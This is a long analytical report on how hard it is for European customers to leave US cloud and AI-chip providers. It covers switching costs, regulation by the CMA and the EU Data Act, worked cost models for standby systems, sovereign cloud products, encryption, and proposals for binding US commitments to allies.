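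Contracts for AI chips can be stricter. Some are "take-or-pay", which means the customer pays for reserved capacity even if it goes unused. *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes data centre operators that borrow to buy chips and repay the loans from customers' rental payments. Their lenders have a strong reason to oppose letting customers leave early.

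Software licences can also make the same work more expensive on another cloud. The CMA found that Microsoft charged AWS and Google more for some of its products than it charged some customers of its own cloud. In most cases, customers also could not use their existing licences for certain products on AWS or Google. A company that leaves Azure but still needs Microsoft's SQL Server database may therefore pay more for it.

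### Code written for one kind of chip

AI developers mostly write their models in general frameworks such as PyTorch, which work with several kinds of chip. To speed up training, they also use kernels, small programs tailored to one kind of chip. Kernels for Nvidia's chips (GPUs) are usually written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and do not run on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. A team that switches between GPUs and TPUs has to find or write replacement kernels and reorganise how thousands of chips share the work. It also has to check that the model still learns properly, because small differences in arithmetic can build up over a long training run.

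CUDA ties a customer to Nvidia more than to any cloud provider, since most large providers outside China rent out Nvidia chips. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are each available mainly through the company that designed them, so a customer that has built its system around either has fewer providers to switch to. Nvidia chips are the safer choice for a customer that wants to be able to leave a US provider, although they leave it exposed to US export controls.

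Even a customer with portable code can move only if another provider has enough free chips. A large training job needs thousands of them in one place, with very fast connections between them. Clifford Chance notes that electricity, grid connections and water for cooling are now critical to new capacity, as well as access to chips. S&P Global says that European providers such as OVHcloud, IONOS and Scaleway offer legal independence but lack the scale and AI capabilities of the big US platforms.

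### Why so few customers switch

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent almost two years investigating the cloud market after the communications regulator, Ofcom, referred it in 2023. The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) reports that less than 1% of customers change provider each year. The CMA concluded that technical barriers and egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out, lock customers into their first choice. AWS and Microsoft each hold 30–40% of the market for rented infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area, and the CMA concluded that both had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital.

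The 1% figure does not prove that customers are trapped. Some customers told the CMA that they were satisfied or had only recently moved to the cloud, and so had never considered switching. Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) calls the market intensely competitive and points out that Google's cloud grew faster than its two larger rivals at the end of 2025. Ofcom's *Cloud services market study final report* found that providers compete mainly for customers who are moving to the cloud for the first time, so there can be both competition for new customers and some lock-in of existing ones.

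Cloud providers offer discounts and free credits to win new customers, who then seldom leave. Economists would expect this pattern in a market with high switching costs, and *The Economics of the Cloud* (Biglaiser, Crémer and Mantovani, 2024) examines the cloud in these terms. Suppose a customer that plans five years ahead would have to spend $2 million on engineering and $250,000 on an egress fee to leave. Its provider can charge up to $450,000 a year more than a rival before a move saves the customer money. If the egress fee were abolished, the provider could still charge up to $400,000 a year more.

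The CMA's investigators recommended that it consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board chose to work with voluntary changes instead. Both companies agreed to waive egress fees for UK customers who switch for at least 180 days, up from 90 days at AWS and 60 at Microsoft. Transferring 5 petabytes over a 10-gigabit line at 80% of capacity takes about 58 days, almost all of Microsoft's previous limit. The waiver now also covers customers who move only one service.

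The CMA's *Appendix N* explains that the waivers were less generous before these changes. AWS gave customers enough credit to transfer their stored data out once, but a customer running two systems during a move may have to transfer some of it several times. Microsoft issued its credit only after the customer had moved everything and cancelled all its Azure subscriptions. Both companies reserved the right to change their terms.

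Microsoft and Amazon promised the CMA that they would write the new terms into their UK contracts. That gives customers a stronger commitment than Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* suggests when it describes the promises as non-binding. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, still doubts that voluntary arrangements will have a real impact, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*.

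In October 2026 the CMA reported that both companies had removed switching fees, begun connecting their data centres directly to rivals' and introduced AI tools that automate some of the technical steps. It now wants them to make identity systems work better across clouds and remove obstacles to moving software designed to be portable. On 19 November it began collecting evidence from developers about identity systems and Kubernetes, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

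The CMA also proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, including Windows Server and SQL Server. This would let the regulator act on Microsoft's licensing terms for rival clouds, according to *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026), by the London law firm Macfarlanes. A final decision is due by 13 February 2027. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft disputes the CMA's view and says its products are open and work with others.

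These measures help least with the moves that would reduce a customer's exposure to the US government. The planned direct connections link AWS, Microsoft and Google, all American companies, and other providers have to ask to be included. A British ministry that moves from AWS to Google gains a choice of supplier but remains exposed to the same US orders. The CMA says questions of sovereignty are for the government to decide.

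### What the EU Data Act changes

The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers in the EU a legal right to switch provider with no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to help the customer complete the move. If the move is technically impossible in that time, the provider must explain why within 14 working days and may take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the period once, as our company would need to do for its 46-day transfer. After the period ends, the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.

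Until 12 January 2027, the EU Data Act lets a provider charge a customer no more for switching than the switch costs the provider. From that date, the provider may not charge for switching at all, and that includes egress fees. The Act does not count early termination penalties as switching charges, so a customer that has committed to spend $4.5 million and leaves early may still owe much of it. A very large penalty could be challenged, because the Act also forbids providers to put commercial obstacles in the way of switching.

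The ban helps less with a standby system. A customer that regularly copies data to a second provider is using two services in parallel, and the first provider may still pass on the cost of the transfers. One customer told Jigsaw that running its work across several clouds cost it ten times as much in egress fees as a switch would.

The technical duties depend on the type of service. A provider of rented machines must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the features that the old and new services share, but it does not have to rebuild its service on a rival's cloud. Providers of databases, other platforms and finished software must offer open interfaces free of charge and follow EU interoperability standards once the European Commission lists them in an official register. If no standard exists, they must let customers export their data in a common machine-readable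 format.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to relax some of these duties for older contracts. The exemptions would cover services from smaller providers, as well as services, other than rented machines, that a provider had largely adapted to one customer. The proposal kept the ban on switching charges.

Lawmakers can abolish egress fees, shorten notice periods and stop a software company from charging more when its products run on a rival's cloud. They can also require common standards, which reduce the work of rewriting software, but only for features that both providers offer. Customers would still have to wait for the transfer, pay to run two systems and train staff. Switching rules also do not increase the supply of spare AI chips.

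The Data Act also depends on the provider being legally free to help. If US sanctions forbid AWS to deal with a customer, the customer's right under EU law to a 30-day handover does not lift the ban. AWS would face a conflict of laws like the one over Bank Melli's phone lines, and the customer might wait years for a court to settle it.

### An archive, a business application and an AI training job

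The table compares moving our company's 5-petabyte archive with moving a business application and an AI training job. The application has a 20-terabyte database and relies on several services that only its current provider offers. The AI job trains a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 15 trillion words and word fragments. A saved copy of the half-trained model takes up about 14 terabytes, and the text takes up about 60 terabytes.

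| | Archive | Business application | AI training job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to move | 5,000 terabytes | 20 terabytes | 74 terabytes |
| Egress fee at AWS's list price | $253,800 | About $1,750 | About $6,000 |
| Transfer at 10 gigabits a second | 46 days | Between 4 and 5 hours | About 16 hours |
| Largest costs | The egress fee and the second copy | Rewriting, testing and licences | Finding free chips, paying for idle ones and adapting the code |
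| Effect of abolishing the fee | Large | Negligible | Negligible |

Moving the archive takes little new software, since most providers store ordinary files and many accept the same commands as Amazon's storage service. The ban on switching charges therefore removes a large share of the cost of the move. If ten engineers need six months to rewrite the business application, their work costs $1 million, to which the egress fee adds less than 0.2%.

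For the AI job, the rent on the chips far exceeds any charge for data. If it uses 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each, the rent is

10,000 × 24 × $3 = $720,000 a day

A customer with a take-or-pay contract has to keep paying for its old cluster while it tests a new one, so 30 days of testing on a second cluster of the same size adds $21.6 million. If the new cluster uses the same Nvidia chips, the code may need only small changes and testing may take much less time. Changing to TPUs could take months, though the team could do much of that work on a few chips before renting the rest. A customer training on video instead of text might also have petabytes of data to move, which would add the archive's costs.

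All these figures apply only if one customer leaves at a time and finds capacity elsewhere. If a political crisis led many European customers to leave US providers in the same month, they would compete for the same few large clusters and the same experienced engineers. Prices would rise, and some customers would find no comparable AI capacity at any price.

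## When leaving or keeping a backup is worth the cost

A customer can compare the cost of leaving with the cost of staying if it estimates three numbers: p, the chance of a cutoff in a given year; L, the loss for each day without service; and D, the number of days until work resumes. A customer that stays with its provider and prepares nothing should expect to lose, on average,

p × L × D

a year. It can pay to reduce this loss in two ways. A standby, which is a tested second place to run essential work, shortens D. Moving to a provider under another government lowers p, though not to zero, because the new provider may still depend on foreign chips or software.

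### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. A European company pays a US cloud provider €10 million a year and would lose €0.5 million for each day without service. After a cutoff, it would need 60 days to resume work, or 5 days with a standby that costs €1 million a year. A European provider would charge €2 million a year more. The move would cost another €6 million, or €1.2 million a year over five years, bringing the added cost to €3.2 million a year. After moving, the company would still face a 0.5% yearly chance of a 60-day outage.

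In millions of euros a year, the three choices cost:

Staying: p × 0.5 × 60 = 30p

Standby: 1 + (p × 0.5 × 5) = 1 + 2.5p

Moving: 3.2 + (0.005 × 0.5 × 60) = 3.35

| Yearly chance of a cutoff | Staying | Standby | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €0.03 million | €1.00 million | €3.35 million |
| 1% | €0.30 million | €1.03 million | €3.35 million |
| 5% | €1.50 million | €1.13 million | €3.35 million |
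| 15% | €4.50 million | €1.38 million | €3.35 million |

Keeping a standby costs less than staying when the yearly chance of a cutoff, p, is above about 3.6%, or roughly one cutoff every 27 years. Moving costs less than staying when p is above about 11%, but it costs less than a standby only when p is above about 94%.

The standby costs as much each year as two days of lost work and saves 55 days of lost work in a cutoff, so it pays if the yearly chance of a cutoff is above 2 in 55, or 3.6%. The threshold is the same for a smaller company if its standby also costs two days' losses. Most smaller companies would lose far less than €0.5 million a day, so their standby would have to cost far less too. According to IT Pro's *US cloud 'kill switch' is as dangerous as ransomware, European businesses fear*, most small businesses in one survey put the loss from a day offline at €5,000 to €9,999, and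 only 29% of large ones expected to lose more than €100,000.

### Short and permanent cutoffs

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the outage lasts 60 days. If it lasts 18 days, as the export controls on Anthropic's models did, the standby is worth its cost only if the chance of a cutoff is above about 15% a year. If it lasts a week, as Nayara's did, the standby saves two days of losses, which equals its annual cost, so the company would need a cutoff every year to break even.

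If the cutoff is permanent, the company has to rebuild everything elsewhere, and 60 days looks optimistic. In Capgemini Research Institute's *Digital sovereignty* (2026), a survey of 1,300 executives, only 13% said they could leave a critical provider within three months. Another 41% said they would need three to 12 months, 36% said more than a year, and 10% said they had no viable alternative. Capgemini is a consultancy with an interest in the subject, and the question covered suppliers of hardware and network connections as well as cloud providers. A company might also move faster in an emergency than it normally plans to.

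Suppose the rebuild takes 270 days and the migration costs €6 million, with or without a standby. A company without a standby also loses €135 million in lost work, while one with a standby that can carry the load throughout loses €2.5 million. The standby is worth having if the chance of a cutoff is above about 0.8% a year. Many companies would fail long before day 270, as Amsterdam Trade Bank did within 16 days of being sanctioned by the US, and would lose the value of the whole business.

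### When the standby fails too

A second US provider is a poor standby against US sanctions, because a sanctioned company would lose both providers and waste the €1 million a year it spent on the standby. The second provider still helps if the government's order covers only the first, or if the first has a technical failure. If half of all cutoffs hit both providers, the probability of a cutoff at which a standby is worth keeping doubles to about 7.3%.

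*Digital dependence of the financial sector*, by the Dutch markets regulator (AFM) and central bank (DNB), reports that financial institutions most often keep their backup systems with the same cloud provider, in another of its regions. This protects against a fire in a data centre but not against a government order to the provider's head office. According to PayTechLaw's *ECB Guide on Cloud Outsourcing*, European Central Bank guidance suggests that banks back up critical functions by using several providers, data centres in different places, or a mix of cloud and other systems. A bank could therefore follow the guidance by using data centres in different places and still be fully exposed to a cutoff if one provider ran them all.

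A standby can also fail because too many customers need it at once. AFM and DNB warn that fallback arrangements may prove inadequate when institutions share the same dependencies, and they found that existing contingency plans largely don't cover the simultaneous loss of several major providers. Suppose a crisis makes so many customers look for new capacity that an unprepared company needs 180 days to resume work. Our company's standby still starts in 5 days if it has reserved machines for its sole use, but the company might wait 120 days if it has only a place in a shared pool.

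The table shows the cheapest choice in each case, with the cost of moving held at €3.35 million.

| Situation | Stay if p is below | Keep a standby if p is between | Move if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.6% | 3.6% and 94% | 94% |
| Permanent cutoff, 270 days to rebuild | 0.8% | 0.8% and 28% | 28% |
| Both providers always cut off together | 11% | Never | 11% |
| Many customers at once, standby machines reserved | 1.1% | 1.1% and 94% | 94% |
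| Many customers at once, standby machines shared | 3.3% | 3.3% and 3.9% | 3.9% |

Moving does much better in the last row because a company that moved before the crisis already has its machines. Reserving spare machines solves the same problem but can cost far more than €1 million. For the 10,000-chip training job priced earlier at $720,000 a day, an idle second cluster would cost about $263 million a year. A company training a model would do better to store copies of its data and partly trained model elsewhere and accept a delay.

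### What the model leaves out

The example treats all of the company's systems alike, although some matter far more than others. Suppose the payment system accounts for €0.4 million of the €0.5 million daily loss, and a standby for it alone costs €0.3 million a year. That standby is worth its cost if the annual chance of a cutoff is above 1.4%. Covering everything else would cost the remaining €0.7 million a year and be worth it only if the chance is above about 13%. A company that finds a full standby too expensive may therefore still want a partial one.

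Losses from an outage also don't grow by the same amount each day. In a July 2026 survey by Proton, the Swiss email company, 54% of 1,500 business leaders in Britain, France and Germany said their company would have to shut down after a day or less without its digital tools. That figure is probably high, because the question also covered cyberattacks and Proton sells backup services. But a company that can't survive two days offline gets no benefit from a standby system that starts on the fifth day. It needs one that is already running, which costs more.

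A company may also sensibly pay more than its expected loss when the worst case is bankruptcy, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they lose to fire on average. When a bank decides how much to prepare, it leaves out the losses that shops and employers would suffer if its payments stopped. If other banks go down at the same time, the bank may even lose less than it would alone, because its customers can't switch to a rival, but the damage to the economy is much greater. This gives regulators a reason to require more preparation than banks would choose.

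The model covers only cutoffs, and keeping a backup on standby does not protect against compelled access. A customer worried mainly about surveillance has to estimate the probability of compelled access and the harm it would cause, and may find moving or encryption worth paying for even where staying is the better choice under the model.

The hardest number to estimate is p. We can't tell from past cutoffs whether the yearly risk of a country-wide cutoff is 5% or 0.1%, and the example's 3.6% threshold lies between the two. Opinion polls don't help, because someone who considers the risk real could put the yearly chance at 1% or at 30%. The European's *Europe launches ‘anti-kill switch’ cloud shield as Trump fears grip Brussels* reports a January poll of 5,079 people across the EU in which 59% called a sudden US restriction on digital services a "real and concrete risk".

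The model is better used in reverse, with the company working out its threshold and then judging whether its own risk is plausibly higher. The Bavarian dairy's threshold is one cutoff in 27 years, and it can probably conclude without much research that its risk is lower. A refiner with a Russian shareholder can probably conclude that its risk is above its threshold. The judgment is harder for a European ministry, because its risk depends mostly on whether relations between allies break down.

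### The value of waiting

A company can't recover the €6 million migration cost if it later regrets moving, so the move is worth delaying if the company expects to learn something important soon.

Waiting can be better than moving at once, even when moving has the lower expected yearly cost. Suppose the company thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 25% and expects to find out which within a year. At the average of 13%, staying costs €3.9 million a year and moving costs €3.35 million, so waiting costs an extra €0.55 million in the first year. After that the company moves if p is 25% and stays if it is 1%, which brings its average yearly cost down to about €1.8 million, compared with €3.35 million if it had moved at once.

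The cost of moving may also fall. The EU's ban on switching charges takes effect in January, and AI coding tools may make software cheaper to rewrite. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed sovereignty tiers for cloud services. Heiber (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce business lobby, argues that the tiers would make it difficult for US companies to handle the EU's more sensitive work. A company that moves before the tiers are final could find that its new provider does not qualify for the work the company wants to do.

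Waiting makes sense only if the company will learn about the danger before it loses service. Anthropic's customers had almost no warning, and Nayara says it had none. Standby protects the company while it waits, and the company can cancel it later. At the average risk of 13%, standby costs about €1.3 million in the first year, far less than staying unprotected or moving.

### How prepared customers are

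Surveys give different figures for how many companies have even a basic plan. In Proton's survey, 44% had a continuity plan that they tested regularly, 36% had one that they did not test and 13% had an informal one. DIHK (2026), a survey by the German chambers of industry and commerce, which do not sell cloud services, found that 30% of firms had an IT emergency plan in 2025, down from 31% in 2024. Part of the difference is probably because Proton surveyed only people involved in their company's technology, security or continuity decisions, who are more likely to work somewhere with a plan.

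Both surveys asked about emergencies in general, but a plan for ransomware may assume that Microsoft is still there to help. Proton's questions about particular systems are more revealing. Only 34% of companies had a fallback for email, and about 27% had one for login security. If staff sign in to the backup through the main provider's identity system, a cutoff could lock them out of the backup too.

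Companies seem more confident than these figures justify. According to *Navigating Digital Resilience 2026* (2026) by SUSE, which sells open-source software, 45% were very confident that they could maintain core operations if a foreign government suddenly restricted their main cloud provider. But *Nine-in-ten businesses can't ditch their cloud provider* (Woollacott, 2026) reports research in which most businesses said moving would take weeks or months. Both results could be true if many companies have a good standby for their core work, but that is doubtful because few have a fallback for email.

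Testing matters in the model. If an untested standby has only an even chance of working, and the company waits the full 60 days when it fails, the threshold for paying €1 million a year for it rises from 3.6% to 7.3%.

Going without a standby can be reasonable. heise online's *Cloud dependency* reports on a survey of 155 managers in German-speaking countries by the consultancy Lünendonk & Hossenfelder, in which 83% considered a cutoff by a cloud provider realistic but only 57% had an exit strategy. If "realistic" means a 1% chance each year, the company in our example is right not to buy a standby. Having no plan is harder to defend, because a plan is cheap. If keeping one up to date costs €50,000 a year and shortens the outage from 60 days to 50, it saves €5 million in a cutoff and is worth the cost when the annual risk is above 1%.

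## Staying with a foreign provider under added protections

US providers sell products, usually called "sovereign cloud", that are meant to make a cutoff of service less likely or to keep customers' data from the US government. The protection varies a great deal. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the main products and found that they often change the form of a customer's dependence on US companies without ending it.

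Besides cutoff and compelled access, these products face a slower threat, since a government can leave a service running but forbid suppliers from sending it software updates or new chips. The customer notices little at first, but after some months security flaws remain unpatched and failed chips can't be replaced.

### A separate company with local staff

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with its first region in Brandenburg, Germany. Unlike AWS's ordinary commercial regions, this one has its own identity system, billing and internet naming service. According to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a German parent company and its three subsidiaries own the infrastructure and employ the staff. Only people who live and work in the EU run the service day to day, and AWS is gradually restricting those jobs to EU citizens.

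At the launch of its EU cloud, AWS said the service could keep running even if the United States imposed restrictions, DIGIT reported. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cybersecurity agency, said this still had to be tested, according to heise online's *Amazon's EU Cloud*.

On 24 October 2026, AWS disconnected the region from its worldwide private network for several hours and sent the traffic over the public internet. It also shut down a gateway, described in *AWS* (Becker, 2026), that normally brings checked copies of source code and software updates into the EU. AWS told ETN that customers' applications kept working normally (*AWS todisti*).

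The exercise is good evidence that the region can run from hour to hour without American machines, but weak evidence of how it would cope with a long dispute, since few data centres would have trouble going a few hours without updates. In a long dispute, the European staff would have a local copy of the source code, but they would have to maintain software that a much larger company normally develops. They would also need new servers, most of them with American-designed chips.

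Amazon also still owns the German parent company, as Techzine's *Is the AWS European Sovereign Cloud sovereign enough?* points out. Under German law, the owner of a private limited company can normally dismiss its managing directors and give them binding instructions. Directors may refuse an instruction to break the law, but an instruction to end a customer's contract is often legal.

The separation improves the position of a customer under US sanctions. Most sanctions programmes restrict a foreign subsidiary only by barring Americans from helping it provide the service, and Brandenburg mostly runs without their help. But Amazon would still have to decide whether to send updates to a service with a sanctioned customer, and one customer's fees give it little reason to take the risk. The extra commitments in AWS's contract cover data location, governance, independent operation and law-enforcement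 requests, but not continued service to a customer under US sanctions.

If a US court issued a warrant for data in Brandenburg, the main question would be whether Amazon could obtain the data from its subsidiary. AWS says that since it began counting in 2020, it has given the US government no content that a business or government customer stored outside the United States. This is reassuring about criminal investigations but less informative about intelligence demands, which companies may report only in broad numerical ranges and after a delay, according to *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026).

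#### Price and missing features

AWS's sovereign region in Brandenburg costs about 15% more than its Frankfurt region, according to tecRacer's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (2026). For example, a database that costs $1,443.50 in Frankfurt costs €1,426.21 in Brandenburg, or $1,659.70. Both heise online and european.cloud reported that the sovereign region's prices were slightly below the standard ones. They probably compared euros with dollars without converting, since the euro figure is about 1% lower than the dollar figure.

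The company in the earlier example pays its provider €10 million a year, so a 15% premium would cost it €1.5 million. Even if the sovereign region prevented every cutoff, it would cost less than the €1 million standby only if

1.5 < 1 + 2.5p, or p > 20%

This leaves out the cost of moving, since customers' existing accounts don't work in the region and they need new ones. For protection against cutoffs alone, the standby is the better purchase for most companies, though a customer worried about compelled access might still pay the premium.

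The region opened with 90 of AWS's 240 services. Dina (2026), in *Amazon Quick is now available on desktop*, noted that in September 2026 its service list still lacked Amazon Quick, an AI product for office work. In June customers could not use AWS's system for reserving blocks of AI chips in advance, which matters to anyone training a large model. According to AWS, customers can now run open-weight AI models there. Developers publish the weights of these models for anyone to download, so an order like the one Anthropic received could not recall the copies already in Europe.

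### Microsoft's promises and the code in Switzerland

In April 2025 Microsoft promised that Europeans would oversee the data centres in its existing European regions and that it would challenge in court any order to suspend its European operations. The second promise has some value because a judge could block a weak order, but the service might well be off while the judge considered the case. Anthropic's users, for example, lost Fable within hours of the government's letter.

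Microsoft also keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if Microsoft had to stop service. This resembles software escrow, in which a third party holds a supplier's source code and releases it to customers if the supplier fails. The partners would have to turn the code into working programs, install them on machines they control, issue new security credentials and recover the customers' data. They would then have to maintain software they did not write.

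If the partners could not take over Microsoft's data centres, they would also need an enormous number of replacement machines. The United States might try to stop them from using the code, since releasing controlled source code to a foreigner counts as an export. Unless the partners rehearse all this, the Swiss copy of the code would help Europe rebuild over months but would not work as a standby.

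The lawsuit and the code copy are meant for a suspension of Microsoft's European operations as a whole. They offer little to a customer that loses service because it or one of its staff is under sanctions. Chavez cites reports that Microsoft warned the International Criminal Court to disconnect its prosecutor, Karim Khan, or lose service entirely.

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' consent. He said he could not, but that such a transfer had never happened. He also said that Microsoft resists unfounded demands and has to comply with valid ones.

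The answer was just an accurate description of US law, but French politicians treated it as an admission. According to Chavez, Microsoft disclosed in its transparency report for the second half of 2025 that it had handed over content belonging to a business customer in Europe.

### Services run by a local partner

A US provider can also let a European company run the service. S3NS, majority-owned by the French defence and technology group Thales, runs a cloud built on Google's software. Bleu, a joint venture of the telecoms company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini, runs one built on Microsoft's. The French company employs the administrators and controls access to the machines, while Google or Microsoft supplies the software and its updates.

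If the US government ordered Google to cut off a French ministry, the ministry's service would keep running, because Google's staff do not operate the machines. Meinhardt and colleagues also describe the arrangement as a legal "shield" against US demands for data. They consider AWS's wholly owned German companies a narrower shield.

French ownership may not fully protect the data, because the CLOUD Act can also apply to foreign providers that do business in the United States, as Thales, Orange and Capgemini all do. But a US court would first have to decide that it had authority over the French owner and that the owner controlled the data, and both are much less certain than they would be for Amazon.

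Updates are the weak point. A partner can inspect each one before installing it, but there is too much code for inspection to rule out a hidden flaw. If the United States stopped the updates, S3NS and Bleu would have to leave security holes open or repair Google's and Microsoft's software themselves. Their customers would probably have months to move. Meinhardt and colleagues note that sovereign versions of US clouds are more costly and complicated to operate than ordinary ones.

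### Disconnected systems

Google, Microsoft and AWS also supply systems that run with no connection to the provider's own cloud. Some are also disconnected from the internet (air-gapped). Local staff with security clearance run them in the customer's building or at another secure site. Meinhardt and colleagues mention AWS's infrastructure for British intelligence agencies and Google-based systems that the company DNeX operates in Malaysia.

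A properly isolated system gives strong protection against cutoff and compelled access, because the provider can't switch off a machine or copy its data without a way to reach it. Staff still have to carry in and check updates, and the system may stop working if the software needs a new licence key from the provider. The customer also gives up much of the appeal of cloud computing, because it can't rent a large number of extra machines for a few hours.

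Some of these systems may also be less isolated than they seem. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a think tank's warning that many European defence agencies may still be exposed to a cutoff because their systems are closely tied to US providers.

### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. It works well for data in storage or in transit if the customer holds the key. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud lets customers keep their keys outside Microsoft's systems and withdraw access at any time. If a US court then orders Microsoft to produce a stored file, Microsoft can hand over only scrambled data.

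Encryption with customer-held keys normally stops protecting data when the provider's machines process it. To add up a payroll, for example, a processor needs the actual salaries. The customer's key system therefore unlocks the data, and the server holds the readable salaries in its memory, where whoever controls the server could copy them. A customer that never unlocks its data can store it in the cloud but can't run its business there.

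There is a mathematical way around this, called homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on scrambled numbers. In a toy version, the customer picks a secret number, here 1,000, and hides each value by adding a random multiple of it. Suppose 3 becomes 7,003 and 5 becomes 4,005. The provider sees only the hidden values and calculates

7,003 + 4,005 = 11,008

7,003 × 4,005 = 28,047,015

The customer divides each result by 1,000 and keeps the remainder. This gives 8 and 15, the correct sum and product. A real scheme needs a huge secret number and adds small random errors so that nobody can work the secret out. The method is slow because multiplication makes the encrypted numbers grow. In this example, a single multiplication turned four-digit numbers into an eight-digit one, and real schemes need a great deal of extra computation to control this growth. They are far too slow for training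 large AI models.

Confidential computing is more practical. The processor works on readable data only within a protected area of the chip and encrypts whatever it writes to memory, so the provider's administrators can't read the data. Before the customer releases its key, the chip produces a signed report identifying the software running. The customer checks the signature and the software, and withholds the key if the provider has changed anything.

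The customer then has to trust the chip's maker, usually AMD, Intel or Nvidia, all American companies. Chavez thinks confidential computing is improving for running finished AI models but is not yet a complete solution, especially for large-scale training. Encryption also generally leaves metadata exposed, such as who logged in and when.

AWS isolates customers' virtual machines with a system called Nitro, which it designed so that its staff can't read a customer's data during processing. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no mechanism that would let them. This is an obstacle to a demand for data, because AWS can't hand over what it can't read. But AWS also maintains Nitro, so the customer has to trust AWS not to weaken it and hope that no US order could require AWS to do so.

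Customers who want to check the isolation themselves have fewer tools in the sovereign region than elsewhere. In June 2026 the region did not support AWS's Nitro Enclaves or AMD's SEV-SNP memory encryption, two confidential computing features that AWS offers in other regions.

### Promises between governments

Governments can also protect data and supplies by agreement. In 2017 Estonia signed a treaty with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important state records in a data centre there. Estonia wanted the state to keep functioning if an attack, most likely from Russia, destroyed or captured its systems at home. The 1961 convention on diplomatic relations was not written for data centres, so the treaty itself gives this "data embassy" similar protection. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent.

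The treaty limits Luxembourg's territorial jurisdiction, but not US jurisdiction over American companies. If Estonia rented the service from AWS, a US order would have the same force in Luxembourg as in Frankfurt. Ukraine accepted that exposure when it moved government data to AWS after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, because Russia was the more urgent danger. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister at the time, later praised AWS in a video shown at the launch in Brandenburg.

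Chavez reports that the Trump administration promised the United Arab Emirates continued access to American chips as long as it keeps to security terms, which are mainly meant to stop the chips from reaching others. After talks in spring 2026, officials called the promise "ironclad", but it is not a law and does not cover cloud services that American companies provide.

After the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, leaders of the G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies, reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" channel to restore access for vetted allies and companies. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, insisted that Europe was a trusted partner and not a security risk (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*, 2026). The US list of organisations allowed to use Mythos worked much like such a channel, though Commerce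 Secretary Howard Lutnick could change it at will.

Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, urged the EU in a letter to Virkkunen to explore the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic" within its borders, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*. He offered legal certainty, market access and capital, but did not explain how this would work. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* called the idea unrealistic, given Anthropic's patriotic stance and the risk of US retaliation.

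Even with a new head office, Anthropic would have needed a US licence to send the two models to Europe while the order was in force. The US government would also have kept its power over any engineers, data centres and suppliers that stayed in the United States. Meanwhile, it was offering closer ties. Days before the letter became public, Bloomberg reported a US proposal that the EU join an AI partnership to secure chip supplies, according to Mediafax's *Austria vrea să aducă în Europa una dintre cele mai puternice companii*.

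### Whether Washington can bind itself

Pablo Chavez, who has held public policy posts at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, argues that no product or European ownership rule can solve the problem, because the US government holds the power to cut off service or demand data. A lawful order overrides a provider's contract, and even a European-owned service may rely on American chips, software and updates. Chavez concludes that only the US government can limit these powers, and that it should offer binding rules to allies that meet security conditions.

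Under his proposal, the government could cut off an ally only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users or a serious security breach. It would normally name the law it was using and give the ally notice and a chance to fix the problem. A full cutoff would be the last resort, and AI systems that support essential public services would keep running even then.

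Chavez proposes separate rules for data. US investigators would normally approach a foreign public body or critical infrastructure operator directly, or through its government, before turning to its cloud provider. He would also write into law the safeguards on foreign surveillance that now rest on a presidential order. Section 702, the main surveillance statute, lapsed in June 2026, though collection under existing certifications continues into 2027.

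He suggests testing the terms in the American AI Exports Program, through which the US government supports sales of American AI abroad. Each deal would bind both the government and the companies, and Congress would later turn the terms into law.

These rules might not have prevented the June order. Lutnick's stated concern was use by foreign military intelligence, which is one of the reasons Chavez would allow, and officials would surely have called the case an emergency. But Chavez would also require the narrowest restriction that meets the concern, so officials would have had to explain why a hospital in Lyon needed to lose access along with the Chinese military.

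An ally could reasonably object that the next administration may withdraw whatever this one promises. Chavez largely accepts this, noting that President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office and that the government's powers over providers are in permanent statutes. He argues that breaking a repeated public promise would harm the United States, and that a statute would be much harder to undo. But Congress would have to pass that statute, and in 2024 it expanded the government's surveillance powers over providers.

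Chavez's example of GPS, the American satellite navigation system, suggests that a promise is more durable when the party making it gives up the ability to break it. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000. In 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so, which no later president can reverse by order alone. An ordinary cloud provider can't offer this, because running machines requires being able to stop them. A disconnected system comes closest. Chavez acknowledges that even the GPS commitment did not persuade Europe to give up Galileo, its own satellite system.

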